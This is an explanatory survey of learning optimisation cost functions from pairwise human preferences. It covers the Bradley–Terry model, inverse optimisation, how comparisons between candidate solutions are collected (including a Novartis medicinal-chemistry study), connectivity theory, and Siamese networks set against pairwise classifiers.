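# Learning cost functions from pairwise preferences for use in optimisation

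## Why an objective may have to be learned, and how comparisons help

Learning a cost function from pairwise preferences is a way to build an optimisation objective when nobody can write one down. People compare two candidate solutions at a time and say which they prefer. A statistical model turns their answers into a numerical cost, and an optimiser then searches for a solution with the lowest cost. Researchers have tried the method on problems including routes, hospital allocations, computer configurations and the look of computer graphics.

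### The parts of an optimisation problem

A hospital ward's monthly roster makes a convenient example. The *decision variables* are whatever the planner may choose: for each nurse and each shift, a variable equals 1 if the nurse works that shift and 0 if not. The *constraints* are the rules that no roster may break, such as a minimum number of nurses on every shift and a minimum rest between shifts. A roster that satisfies all of them is *feasible*. Even a small ward has far more feasible rosters than anyone could list, so the planner needs some way to rank them. That is the job of the *cost function*, or *objective*, which gives every roster a single number, lower being better. (Much of the literature works with *utility*, which is the same thing with the sign reversed.) A *solver* is the program that searches the feasible rosters for one of low cost. In symbols, the problem is to

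minimise c(x, z) over x, subject to g(x, z) ≤ 0,

where x is a candidate solution, z is the *context* (this month's leave requests and expected patient numbers, say) and g collects the constraints.

The constraints are usually easier to specify than the cost, because they come from contracts, labour law and physics. The cost is commonly a weighted sum of measurable *features* of a solution, such as hours of overtime and the number of broken weekends. Somebody has to choose the weights, which means deciding how many hours of overtime are as bad as one broken weekend. Few head nurses have a figure ready, and if they invent one, the solver will trade weekends for overtime at exactly that rate. *Dynamic Weight Setting for Personnel Scheduling with Many Objectives* describes such hand-crafted weights as "very difficult to set" so that the result matches what users expect.

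Even well-chosen weights can miss what people care about. Suppose a month has twelve broken weekends to share among twelve nurses. One roster gives each nurse one, while another gives three nurses four each and the rest none. A weighted sum of broken weekends is the same for both, but the nurses would not consider them equally good. The planner can add a fairness term, but must then decide whether fairness means a small spread between nurses, a light load for the worst-off nurse or something else, and choose a weight for it. *Inverse Optimality for Fair Digital Twins* (Masti, Basciani and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in city planning. Pinto and colleagues had built an optimisation model for placing parks, trees and green walls, and had tuned its coefficients for social and aesthetic acceptability by hand. Residents can react very differently to two plans that are equally optimal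 in such a model.

Looks also matter in delivery routing. *Aesthetic considerations for the Min-Max K-Windy Rural Postman Problem* (Plana, Corberán and colleagues) notes that, according to practitioners, the visual appeal of a set of routes strongly affects whether a client accepts the plan. *Visual attractiveness in routing problems* (Rossit, Vigo and colleagues, 2018) found no single accepted way to measure that appeal, because it is subjective. It also reports that routes with fewer crossings and more compact shapes usually add distance and working time, but cost less to put into practice and please the people who have to use them. A solver that minimises distance alone does not weigh these benefits against the extra distance.

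*Uncovering expert objectives in production planning via inverse optimization* (Dixit, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) studies a Dow chemical plant that makes eight products in rotation. It lists reasons why the right objective for such a plant is often unknown: some costs, such as wear on equipment, are hard to measure; the model leaves out uncertainty about demand; nobody has settled how cost ranks against flexibility or customer satisfaction; a choice at one plant affects others down the supply chain; or the information was never documented. The obvious objective was to minimise the cost of holding inventory, the only cost with a price attached. But a model that minimised only that cost predicted much lower stocks than the planners actually kept. When the researchers inferred weights for seven possible objectives from past plans, the weight on inventory holding cost was zero. A planner confirmed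 that nobody computed this cost when drawing up a plan; planners watched whether stocks stayed within a desired range.

### Stating the task

An alternative to specifying the objective in numbers is to ask people to compare whole solutions. Defresne, Mandi and Guns (2025), in *Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization*, give the example of a dispatcher who must balance duration, fuel and the drivers' familiarity with the roads. It is difficult to state that balance as numbers but easier to choose between two finished routes, and the choice gives information about the balance.

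Each data point consists of a context z, two feasible solutions A and B, and the respondent's preference between them. The first task is to find a cost function c that gives the preferred solution the lower cost in every comparison, so that c(A, z) < c(B, z) if the respondent preferred A. The second is to minimise c over the feasible set.

In an early example from 2009, *Comparing Apples and Oranges Through Partial Orders*, Kingston and Egerstedt showed thirteen people photographs of nine apples, two at a time, and asked which looked more like an orange. They described each apple by fifteen features and searched for non-negative weights, summing to one, that never gave the preferred apple in a pair a higher cost than the other. The solution used five features, chiefly the amount of green and the width, each with a weight of 0.28. The method needed answers without cycles. If people found apple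 1 more orange-like than apple 2, 2 more than 3, and 3 more than 1, no cost function could agree with all three answers.

Kingston and Egerstedt wanted a cost function rather than just a ranking of nine photographed apples, because a cost function also applies to apples outside that set. Optimisation needs this ability to generalise. As Defresne and colleagues observe, the constraints define the alternatives implicitly, and there can be exponentially many. If the solver is producing a roster, for example, it will almost certainly return one that no respondent ever saw, so the learned cost has to apply beyond the solutions people compared.

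Comparisons do not fully determine c. Replacing c by 2c + 5, or by any other increasing function of c, does not change the order of any pair or which solution has the lowest cost, so this ambiguity is harmless. Gaps in the data are more serious, because many cost functions can fit the same few dozen answers but rank other solutions differently, and the solver searches among those other solutions.

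In practice, a program first generates a varied set of feasible solutions, and respondents compare them in pairs. A training procedure then fits a cost function to their answers, and the solver minimises this learned cost under the original constraints. Masti and colleagues implemented all these steps for a problem of assigning patients from nine counties to 23 medical facilities. Because the constraints were unchanged, every resulting allocation was feasible, whatever the network had learned. Their demonstration used a formula in place of human respondents, so it shows that the steps work together but not whether patients or doctors would find the allocations fairer. Defresne and colleagues instead repeat the comparison and training steps, refitting the cost function after each answer and using the new fit to choose the next pair.

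### From costs to answers: the Bradley–Terry model

Real respondents contradict themselves, most of all when two solutions are close. A strict rule that the cheaper solution always wins would then have no solution at all. The usual remedy is to treat each answer as partly a matter of chance. Under the *Bradley–Terry model*, the probability that a respondent prefers A to B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(c(A) − c(B))).

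If the two costs are equal, the exponential is 1 and the probability is 50%. The respondent picks A 73% of the time if its cost is lower by 1, and 88% of the time if its cost is lower by 2.

Suppose a ward's cost function assigns a cost of 0.5 to each hour of overtime and 1 to each broken weekend. Roster A has ten hours of overtime and three broken weekends, so c(A) = 8. Roster B has four hours and seven broken weekends, so c(B) = 9. The gap is 1, and the model predicts that the head nurse will choose A about 73 times in 100. The prediction depends only on the gap, so costs of 108 and 109 would give the same result.

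Learning infers the gap in cost between options from people's choices. If people choose A over B 88 times in 100, the odds in favour of A are a little over 7 to 1, and the natural logarithm of those odds, about 2, is the gap in cost. When there are many different pairs and few answers on each, training looks for the cost function that makes the whole set of answers most probable, a criterion called *maximum likelihood*.

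The model also gives the cost a unit, which a strict ordering does not. Doubling every cost in the ward example does not change the ranking of rosters, but it raises the predicted probability from 73% to 88%. A large spread in the learned cost can therefore mean either that the respondent cares a great deal or that they answer very consistently, and the model cannot distinguish the two.

### Where the idea came from

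In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, a way to infer distances on a hidden scale from choices between two things. He began from the fact that the same observer judges the same pair differently on different occasions. He supposed that the impression a specimen makes fluctuates around a typical value, following a normal (bell-shaped) curve. These fluctuations reverse the judgement more often when two specimens lie closer together on the scale, so the proportion of "A is better" judgements measures the distance between A and B. In the simplest case, where every specimen's impression fluctuates equally and that amount of fluctuation is the unit of distance, A is judged better 76% of the time if it lies 1 unit above B, and 92% of the time if it lies 2 units above. Thurstone had in mind specimens such as handwriting and children's drawings, where,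 as with the fairness or look of a roster, there is no physical quantity to check the scale against.

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented the logistic version, the formula above, in 1952. Ernst Zermelo had studied the same model in the 1920s as a way to score tournaments, and Elo chess ratings use the same curve with a different scale.

These models assign a score to each item on a fixed list, which is enough to rank chess players, but an optimiser needs a function that also scores items nobody has compared. To provide one, Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, modelled the hidden scores with a *Gaussian process*, which assumes that items with similar features tend to have similar scores. They kept Thurstone's use of the normal curve to model the answers. Their running example, a driver choosing between two routes proposed by an automated adviser,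 was based on work by Fiechter and Rogers (2000) on an agent that learned from such choices.

Two years later, in *Active Preference Learning with Discrete Choice Data*, Brochu, de Freitas and Ghosh moved from describing preferences to optimising them. They had in mind animators and digital artists, who know at once whether a walking figure looks right but cannot write down why. The objective, they wrote, "is simply unknown". They argued that a learned function needs to be accurate only near the best solution, and that questions about the rest of the space waste the user's time.

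Since 2017, the largest use of learning objectives from comparisons has been in AI. Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to collect a numerical reward, and a reward for good behaviour can be as hard to write as a cost function for a good roster. Defresne and colleagues credit Christiano and colleagues (2017) with introducing maximum-likelihood fitting of the Bradley–Terry model to reinforcement learning, where it later became a standard way to align large language models with human preferences. Defresne and colleagues then returned the technique to routing and configuration problems, and believe they were the first to use it for the kind of interactive loop they study.

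### Inverse optimisation

*Inverse optimisation* also recovers an unknown objective, but from decisions rather than comparisons. Chan, Mahmood and Zhu (2021) define it in *Inverse Optimization* as finding an objective, constraints or both that make given decisions exactly or approximately optimal. The Dow study is an example, in which Dixit and colleagues assumed that each of 70 historical production plans was close to the best the planners could have done. They allowed each plan a shortfall ε, the amount by which its cost could exceed that of any feasible alternative, and chose weights that kept the total shortfall small, with a penalty that favoured simple objectives.

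If people's decisions are optimal or nearly so, each observed decision is very informative, because it implies that the chosen plan is at least nearly as good as every other feasible plan. A pairwise comparison gives information about only two solutions, but it does not require the respondent to produce a good one. The model can learn even from a choice between two mediocre rosters.

Past decisions can also mislead. The weights inferred from Dow's past plans suggested that its planners balanced idle time at the plant against stock levels. The planner the researchers interviewed disagreed, because planners do not normally create idle time on purpose. The researchers thought the likely explanation was that the past plans contained a few short gaps, perhaps for outside reasons, which the method had to treat as choices. Asking planners to compare a plan with a gap to one without could have settled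 the point.

A further limit arises when a decision-maker repeatedly faces one fixed linear problem, a case considered in *Pooled Inverse Optimization* (2026). If the best decision is unique, a range of cost functions makes it optimal, and seeing it repeated does not narrow the range. For example, a ward might have to cover at least ten extra hours a week with overtime or agency staff, and always use ten hours of overtime. A hundred such weeks show that an hour of overtime costs the ward less than an agency hour, but not how much less. Asking whether fifteen hours of overtime would be worse than ten agency hours tests whether an agency hour costs more or less than one and a half times as much as an overtime hour.

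The names do not always follow this division. Kingston and Egerstedt called their apple problem "inverse optimization" although their data were comparisons, and the title of Masti and colleagues' paper contains the term "inverse optimality".

### Preference optimisation of neural solvers

Some newer work uses the language of preferences, and even the Bradley–Terry formula, to train a solver rather than to learn a cost function. A *neural solver* is a network that builds a solution step by step, choosing the next city on a tour or the next job on a machine. *BOPO* (Liao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains such a network on pairs of solutions. The network proposes several solutions to the same problem, a program computes the length or completion time of each, and the solution with the lower value in a pair counts as "preferred". The cost function is known from the start, and no human makes the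 comparisons. Training then raises the probability that the network produces the better solution relative to the worse one. The network's own log-probability, averaged over the steps, takes the place of the negative cost in the Bradley–Terry formula.

The appeal of this approach is efficiency, since training can use several of the sampled solutions and not just the best one. *AutoPref* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to search for better training formulas of this type, and it also labels the solution with the lower computed cost as the better one in every pair. *APO2CS* (Yang, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) argues that a "better or worse" label discards how much better one solution is, and restores this information by weighting each pair by the difference in objective value. This is possible only because the objective can be computed, whereas nobody knows the difference in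 objective value when a head nurse chooses between two rosters.

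## Collecting comparisons between candidate solutions

Most studies get their candidate solutions from a solver, a controller or an existing collection, because listing every feasible solution or generating them at random is often impractical. In nurse rostering, for example, there are too many feasible rosters to list, and filling in shifts at random almost never satisfies every rule.

### Where the candidates come from

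Masti and colleagues generated a pool of candidate plans for their hospital problem by solving it repeatedly with a perturbed objective. They first found the plan with the lowest ordinary cost, which is the travel costs plus the cost of opening temporary facilities. For each further run, they randomly shifted the entries of that plan to get a reference point, then had the solver minimise the ordinary cost plus a penalty on the squared distance from that point. The solver still enforced every constraint, so each run gave a feasible plan, and different reference points gave plans that favoured different hospitals. But all of these plans lie around the ordinary optimum, so if people would much prefer a plan of a quite different shape, the pool may contain nothing like it.

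In control problems, a candidate is a *trajectory*, a record of how a system moved and what forces acted on it. In *Learning the MPC objective function from human preferences*, Krupa, El Hasnaouy and colleagues (2025) set out to learn a cost function for *model predictive control*, in which a controller repeatedly solves an optimisation problem to plan a short way ahead and takes only the first step of each plan. They simulated three masses joined by springs and generated 50 trajectories by running simpler controllers with random settings from random starting positions. Each of these controllers minimises a weighted sum of squared positions, speeds and forces, so the pool contains only behaviour that minimising such a sum can produce.

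Despite the paper's title, the preferences came from a formula. The researchers drew the pairs at random from the pool, and the pairs were easy to order. A cost function with random, untrained weights ordered 83% of the test pairs correctly. This is probably partly because the starting positions were random, and a trajectory that starts close to rest will beat one that starts far from it under almost any weights. Pairs that share a context, such as two rosters for the same month, avoid this problem.

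Candidates are easier to generate if the pool ignores some of the constraints. A program could fill rosters at random subject only to minimum staffing, and skip the rules on rest that make the problem hard. The solver will enforce those rules later, and a question about an illegal roster can still reveal how a nurse trades overtime against weekends. However, respondents may reject a roster because it breaks a rule, and the learned cost function then includes a penalty that the constraints make redundant. Feasible rosters may also be a small and untypical part of the pool, in which case few of the questions concern trade-offs that arise in the optimisation.

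Instead of showing solutions, designers can also write *outcome profiles*, such as "twelve hours of overtime, two broken weekends, nobody with more than one". Product surveys often use such profiles, as do surveys about which of two invented patients should receive a kidney. *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model* (De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues) uses a data set of people's choices among six hypothetical cars, each with 21 features, to test theories of choice. Profiles let a designer vary one outcome at a time. But the answers give no information about outcomes missing from the profiles, and a given profile may not match any feasible roster.

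Planners' corrections can supply comparison pairs, since a head nurse who edits a proposed roster presumably prefers the edited version, but a Bradley–Terry model may not fit these pairs well. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the model can represent the preferences whenever the winners and losers for a given context come from separate, independent draws. An edited roster depends heavily on its original, so the proof does not cover such pairs. In a simulation with preferences that no Bradley–Terry model could represent, the fitted model's probabilities were still off by 6.6 percentage points on average after 131,072 comparisons, compared with 2.8 points when the model suited the data.

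### What the respondent sees

The hospital problem has 216 decision variables, too many for anyone to judge a plan by reading their values, but respondents can be shown the plan's consequences instead. Masti and colleagues summarised each plan for their simulated respondent in five figures: the load on each of two particular hospitals, the load on temporary facilities, the largest flow from one county to one facility, and the total demand served. People would find such a summary far easier to judge, but anything it omits, such as one family's very long journey, cannot influence their answers. Some solutions need no summary, because a chemist, for example, can read a molecule's structure directly.

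The designer must also decide whether to show costs that are already known. Masti and colleagues assume that the respondent sees the ordinary cost of both plans. The respondent then weighs that cost against everything else, so the learned cost can replace the whole objective. If the interface hides the known cost, the answers reflect only the remaining preferences. Someone must then choose a weight for adding the learned cost to the known one, although comparisons were meant to spare people that kind of decision.

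If respondents have to choose, their answers to near-ties are roughly random. A "too close to call" option lets them report directly that the gap is small, which forced choices reveal only after many repetitions. However, respondents may also use it to avoid hard questions. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), a method for imitating individual evaluators with a language model, first predicts whether the person has any preference and, if so, then predicts which item they prefer. An interface for people could use the same two steps. Simulated studies often avoid the issue. Krupa and colleagues, for example, removed tied pairs in one of their experiments.

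Showing a third option can change which of the other two people choose, even if comparing three at once seems more efficient. Suppose roster A has less overtime than roster B, B has fewer broken weekends, and a nurse finds them about equally good. Adding a third roster that is worse than B in both respects, but not worse than A in both, tends to make people choose B more often. Psychologists call this the *attraction effect*, and a model that gives each roster a fixed cost, regardless of the others on offer, cannot reproduce it.

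Pairwise choices can still be distorted. De Peuter and colleagues modelled people as perceiving the value of each option with error and also comparing the options feature by feature. They tested this model on data in which people chose the more compact of two voting districts. It predicted held-out choices only slightly better than Bradley–Terry, improving the standard measure of fit by about 2%, but the two models implied very different rankings. In the study that produced the data, small groups had also ranked six sets of districts. Agreement with those rankings was 0.16 for Bradley–Terry and 0.62 for the newer model, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. This is a concern for optimisation because two cost functions can predict choices about equally well and still rank solutions differently.

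Designers can check how reliable the answers are by repeating some questions later with the two sides swapped. A respondent who picks the left-hand roster both times has contradicted themselves, and one who does so often may favour the left of the screen.

### Comparing versus rating

People could instead score each roster from 0 to 100. Ratings seem to contain more information, because two ratings can be turned into a comparison but not the reverse. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) tested this reasoning in seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In each experiment, 100 people were randomly assigned either to give numbers for items or to say which item in a pair had the larger number. The researchers then turned the numbers into comparisons and counted how often each group put a pair in the wrong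 order. Taglines and search results have no right answer, so for these they counted how often people disagreed.

| Task | Error when comparing | Error when rating | Median time, comparing | Median time, rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
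| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing gave fewer errors on all seven tasks. The argument for ratings fails because, as *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) explains, it assumes that both kinds of answer have the same random error. People evidently do not compare two things by scoring each and subtracting. The advantage varied widely, though, and was smallest for taglines, probably the task most like judging a roster. The times also make comparing look somewhat quicker than it is, because they cover the whole task and each comparison deals with two items, so the people who compared may have had fewer answers to give.

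Fewer errors per answer do not settle the matter, since a comparison gives only a yes or no while a rating can take a hundred values. Shah and colleagues therefore worked out how accurately each method can estimate the scores of d items from n answers in the worst case. For ratings, the mean squared error per item is

d σ² / n,

where σ is the typical size of the random error in one rating. For comparisons under Thurstone's model, the error is also proportional to d σ² / n, with σ now standing for the random error in a comparison, multiplied by a factor that depends on how widely the items' scores spread relative to that error. Both formulas contain d/n, so which method wins depends on the noise and not on the number of items or answers. The theory does not locate the tipping point, because its upper and lower limits for the extra factor differ by at least 400,000 times. The authors' practical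 advice is more useful: try both methods on a few items whose true values are known, and measure the noise.

They also fitted both models to the answers of five people at a time, on three of the tasks. Comparisons gave a smaller squared error than ratings for distances (0.17 against 0.33) and piano notes (0.44 against 0.51). Ratings gave a smaller error for spelling mistakes (0.350 against 0.358), but the difference was much smaller than the variation between repetitions. Comparisons recovered the order of the items better on all three tasks, and the order matters more for optimisation than the scores do.

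More recent work finds a similar pattern when a language model gives the answers. *LILO* (2025) describes an optimisation method in which a language model interprets a person's written feedback. The utility estimates were more reliable, and the solutions better, when the model compared outcomes in pairs than when it scored each outcome between 0 and 1. *LLM-to-Flow Distillation* (2026), on language models as judges of scientific designs, also suggests using their judgements as preferences rather than numerical rewards.

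### The Novartis chemists

Medicinal chemists decide which molecules are worth making and testing, and much of that judgement is hard to write down. In earlier studies, chemists who filtered lists of molecules agreed only weakly, and those who rated molecules gave scores with low to fair correlation. In *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning*, Choung, Vianello and colleagues (2023) instead asked 35 chemists at Novartis to imagine an early search for a new drug and choose which of two molecules they would follow up. The researchers kept the question vague so that the chemists would answer quickly and by instinct.

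The molecules came from ChEMBL, a public database. Filters for size, drug-likeness and known problem structures left about 1.8 million. The researchers grouped these into 1,000 clusters of similar structures and took the two molecules in each pair from different clusters.

Two preliminary rounds, with nine chemists in the first and 14 in the second, tested whether the chemists' preferences contained anything to learn. Everyone in a round judged the same 200 pairs of molecules, plus 20 repeated pairs shown in random order with their left and right positions randomised. After the first round, some chemists complained about "plague vs. cholera" pairs, in which both molecules contained parts known to be toxic, and the researchers began filtering out such molecules.

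They measured agreement with *kappa* statistics, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement between chemists was 0.40 in the first round and 0.32 in the second. If the left and right molecules win about equally often, these values correspond to two chemists agreeing on roughly 70% and 66% of pairs. The drop may reflect the new filter, since removing plainly bad molecules leaves closer calls, but the panel had also changed. Chemists agreed more with their own earlier answers, at 0.60 and 0.59 on average. Individual values ranged from 0.16 to 1, though each is only a rough estimate because it is based on twenty repeats. No chemist clearly favoured one side of the screen.

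Choung and colleagues found better agreement than earlier studies had, and they partly credit the pairwise format. This is plausible because people who rate items in sequence tend to anchor on the first ones they see. But the earlier studies used other molecules and tasks, so the comparison is not controlled.

In the main study, the researchers collected more than 5,000 answers over several months, in batches of 1,000, mostly on pairs whose outcomes were hardest for the current model to predict. No two chemists saw the same pair, and the researchers trained the model as if all 35 were one respondent. Showing each pair to only one chemist spreads the questions over many more molecules, but it makes a real difference of opinion between two chemists indistinguishable from a mistake.

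The study reports performance as *AUROC* rather than the share of pairs ordered correctly. AUROC is the chance that the model gives the first molecule a higher probability of winning in a randomly chosen pair that it won than in one that it lost. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. AUROC rose from 0.60 with 1,000 answers to over 0.74 with 5,000, and had not levelled off. On the pairs from the preliminary rounds, it stayed at about 0.75 after the third batch.

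The score applies to any molecule similar enough to those in the pool. Novartis projects use it to filter large sets of compounds without a chemist inspecting each one. It picked out unattractive molecules that the company's existing structural rules had let through. Its correlation with standard computed properties was at most about 0.4, so it was not just reproducing one of them. It also separated approved drugs from computer-enumerated molecules, which QED, a widely used drug-likeness score, did poorly. But the drugs were much larger than the enumerated molecules, and QED also did well once the researchers left out the larger drugs. When they used the score to guide a program that generates molecules, they found it useful to stop the search before the scores became extreme, because at that point the molecules became odd or invalid. The study did not test whether molecules with good scores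 make better drugs.

### True gaps and connectivity

How much can be learned from five thousand answers depends on which pairs are compared. Pukdee and colleagues identify two properties that govern this: the size of the true gaps between solutions and the *connectivity* of the comparisons.

The smaller the gap between two candidates' true costs, the smaller the error that can reverse their order. If roster A truly costs 8 and roster B 9, a learned cost can misjudge the gap by anything less than 1 and still put A first, but if the true gap is only 0.1, an error of 0.2 can reverse the order. Pukdee and colleagues tested this in a simulation with 16 items by spacing the true scores evenly, which widened the smallest gaps without changing the order. With few comparisons, accuracy rose substantially, mostly because the model now ordered the closest pairs correctly. The benefit shrank as the number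 of comparisons grew.

A designer cannot set the true cost gaps between solutions, because they depend on what the respondent wants. These gaps matter more in optimisation, because a solver has to find the best of many good solutions, which are likely to differ only slightly in cost. Accuracy on randomly drawn pairs can therefore be a poor guide to accuracy on these closer pairs. In the spring-and-mass study, the random weights ordered 83% of test pairs correctly, but the controller that used them had an average cost 83% higher than the controller that used the true weights.

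Connectivity concerns which solutions the questions link together. Suppose a ward's candidates fall into two groups, rosters that rely on long shifts and rosters that rely on short ones, and the head nurse only ever compares rosters within a group. Adding 10 to the cost of every long-shift roster would then change none of the predicted answers, and the solver would have no sound basis for choosing between the groups. Pukdee and colleagues turn this idea into a number that works for any type of cost function. They take two cost functions f and g that the model could represent and compute

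(average of [(f(A) − f(B)) − (g(A) − g(B))]² over the compared pairs) / (variance of f − g over the solutions of interest).

The numerator measures how differently f and g would explain the comparisons, and the denominator how much they differ on the solutions that matter. Connectivity, written λ, is the lowest value of this ratio over all choices of f and g. If λ is close to zero, there are two cost functions that the comparisons can barely tell apart but that score the relevant solutions differently. The two properties meet in a guarantee that holds with high probability for any threshold k:

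accuracy ≥ (share of test pairs with a true gap of at least k) − D·C / (k² λ),

where D is a constant and C grows with the flexibility of the model and shrinks as answers accumulate.

Shah and colleagues showed that, for a fixed list of items, the layout of comparisons strongly affects the error. The squared error grows with the cube of the number of items if they form two groups linked by a single pair, but only with the square if respondents compare every item with every other. A sparse layout does equally well, provided that each item has a few partners and no group is nearly cut off from the rest. With 100 rosters, giving each one six partners takes 300 pairs instead of all 4,950.

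In another simulation, Pukdee and colleagues varied how they drew the losing item. Connectivity was low when nearly all the losers were very poor or nearly all were very good. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. Choosing losers to raise connectivity helped only where the true gaps were already large enough.

They then used four public data sets in which each comparison is between two replies to the same request or post. In one of these, SHP, the replies are comments people wrote on Reddit. They took 10,000 comparisons from each set and used them to train a linear score on top of a fixed language model, Llama-3.1-8B. They tested all four scores on held-out UltraFeedback pairs.

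| Training data | Average learned gap | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF focus on safety, while the test pairs cover general requests. Both sets have low connectivity to the test pairs and did worse than SHP despite having larger gaps. SHP has the best connectivity but did worse than UltraFeedback, which the researchers attribute to UltraFeedback's larger gaps.

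UltraFeedback may have won simply because the test pairs also came from UltraFeedback. The gaps in the table are also between learned scores, not the true gaps in the theory, and a larger learned gap may just mean more consistent answers. Another AI model supplied the test labels, so "accuracy" here means agreement with that model. The results for SHP and the two safety sets are better evidence because none of the three shares a source with the test pairs. Even there the pattern holds only loosely, since PKU-SafeRLHF has about a quarter of HH-RLHF's connectivity but scored slightly higher.

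### People, formulas and language models as respondents

Human answers are slow and expensive to collect, so many studies generate answers from a formula instead. This provides any number of answers for free, and because the researcher knows the true cost function, they can measure exactly how far the learned one falls short. Masti and colleagues imitated complicated human tastes with the Rosenbrock function, a standard optimisation test problem with a long curved valley. They also reversed some answers at random to imitate mistakes, but real mistakes are unlikely to be spread so evenly. People mostly make mistakes on close pairs, and effects such as attraction bias their answers in a particular direction.

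Language models can stand in for human decision-makers. *Let's Have a Conversation* (2026) gives them varied profiles and uses them to test AI assistants for optimisation problems. The paper argues that this costs less than using human participants and makes the tests easier to repeat. When a better assistant appears, the original participants may no longer be available, but anyone can recreate the simulated ones.

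The Novartis data can be used to test whether a language model answers as an expert would. *Submissions and Reflections from the 2024 Large Language Model (LLM) Hackathon* (Zimmermann, Bazgir and colleagues, 2024) includes a project that put 900 of the chemists' questions to several models. The models matched the chemists' choices between 49% and 61% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and GPT-4o did best. *A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities* (Mirza, Alampara and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with the first paper, used 1,000 of the questions. It found that models often did no better than chance, even though the best model in the study answered almost twice as many ordinary chemistry questions correctly as the best human chemist.

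Chemists agreed on only about two-thirds of the preliminary pairs, so 61% is closer to the practical maximum than it looks. Far stronger models have since replaced the ones tested, which date from 2024, so the figures don't show how well current models would do.

A language model may answer comparison questions for a person more accurately if it has that person's own words. *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (2025) proposes that students write down which courses they want and a language model then answers the comparison questions for them. Giving the model only the text and the question often produced wrong answers, especially when the text was long and mentioned many courses, so the researchers had the model reason through a fixed series of steps first. In their tests, a second language model wrote the students' descriptions from a known utility function. *Accelerated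 Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (2025) likewise uses language models both to play the bidders in an auction and to act for them, and acknowledges that the realism of its results depends on how well a language model mimics human answers. A language model may interpret a description written by another model more easily than one written by a student.

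## Siamese networks and other models that score a solution

The type of function fitted to people's comparisons of solutions needs to be flexible enough to match what they want and simple enough for a solver to minimise.

### One network, used twice

A *Siamese network* is a single neural network applied to both solutions in a pair. Huang, Filstroff and colleagues (2022) use one in *Bayesian Optimization Augmented with Actively Elicited Expert Knowledge* to capture an expert's sense of where the best settings for an expensive experiment might be.

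For rosters, the network takes a roster's features and the context and outputs a single number, the roster's cost. The program runs rosters A and B through the network with the same *weights* (the network's adjustable numbers) to get c(A) and c(B). The Bradley–Terry formula then converts the difference between these costs into the probability that the respondent prefers A. The formula's S-shaped curve is called the *sigmoid* function. The program compares this probability with the actual answer and adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

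The smallest network is a weighted sum, which makes the adjustment easy to follow. In the ward example from earlier, each hour of overtime costs 0.5 and each broken weekend costs 1. Roster A (ten hours, three weekends) costs 8 and roster B (four hours, seven weekends) costs 9, so the network gives A a 73% chance of being preferred. If the head nurse picks B, the error is 0.73, the probability the network gave to the rejected roster. Each weight changes by the error multiplied by the difference between the rosters in that feature (A minus B) and a small step size, such as 0.01. A has six more hours of overtime, so the weight on overtime rises by 0.044. It has four fewer broken weekends, so the weight on weekends falls by 0.029. The costs become 8.35 and 8.97, and the predicted chance of A drops to 65%.

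Larger networks have *hidden layers*, which combine the inputs into intermediate quantities used to compute the final score. The program still adjusts each weight by working out how it affected A's score and B's, subtracting one effect from the other and multiplying by the error. Because the same weights score every roster, each correction also changes the scores of rosters that were not in the question.

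After training, the solver uses a single copy of the network as the cost function to minimise. As Masti and colleagues point out, the Siamese arrangement is a way of training and not a separate class of model. It works for any function that scores each solution and that a program can adjust in small steps.

The two rosters in a question normally share a context, so any amount the network adds to the cost of every roster for that month cancels out in the subtraction. The answers therefore cannot show whether March's rosters are worse overall than April's. This does not affect a solver's choice among rosters for March, but it means learned costs from different months are not comparable.

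### Why a classifier of pairs is unsuitable

A more obvious design is to join the two solutions into one input and train a network to output the probability that the first is better. Huang and colleagues rejected this design because the network would learn to predict answers without learning the expert's underlying function.

The network might favour A when A comes first and B when B comes first, because nothing forces it to give consistent answers when the order changes. Showing each training pair in a random order helps, but *A Comparison of Contextual and Non-Contextual Preference Ranking for Set Addition Problems* (2021) notes that this does not guarantee consistency. According to *DT-PBO* (2025), which fits decision trees to comparisons, training on both orders doubles the data and makes a tree learn two separate rules for the same preference.

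Language models that judge two texts at once have this weakness too. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) tested six of them and found that swapping the texts changed the verdict mostly on close pairs, which matter most in optimisation.

The network's preferences may also form a cycle, in which it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. According to *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026), earlier research found that such cycles are common in language models and that weaker models produce more of them. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, cycles correlated strongly (0.93) with inconsistency under swapping, so most of them probably reflect inconsistent choices between close options. Removing the inconsistency under swapping does not necessarily remove cycles, however. *SortNet* (2023) describes a network with paired hidden units whose shared weights make its answers reverse correctly when the inputs are swapped, but it can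 still produce cycles because each hidden unit receives both items.

Finally, such a classifier gives a solver no cost to minimise. If there are only twenty options, a program can go through the list and keep the better of each pair. When there are too many to list, exact solvers calculate a lower bound on the cost of a whole group of rosters and discard the group if that bound is too high. They cannot do this with a classifier of pairs, because it does not assign costs. A program could still make small changes to a roster and keep those that the classifier labels as better, but if those labels form a cycle, the program could return to the same few rosters for ever.

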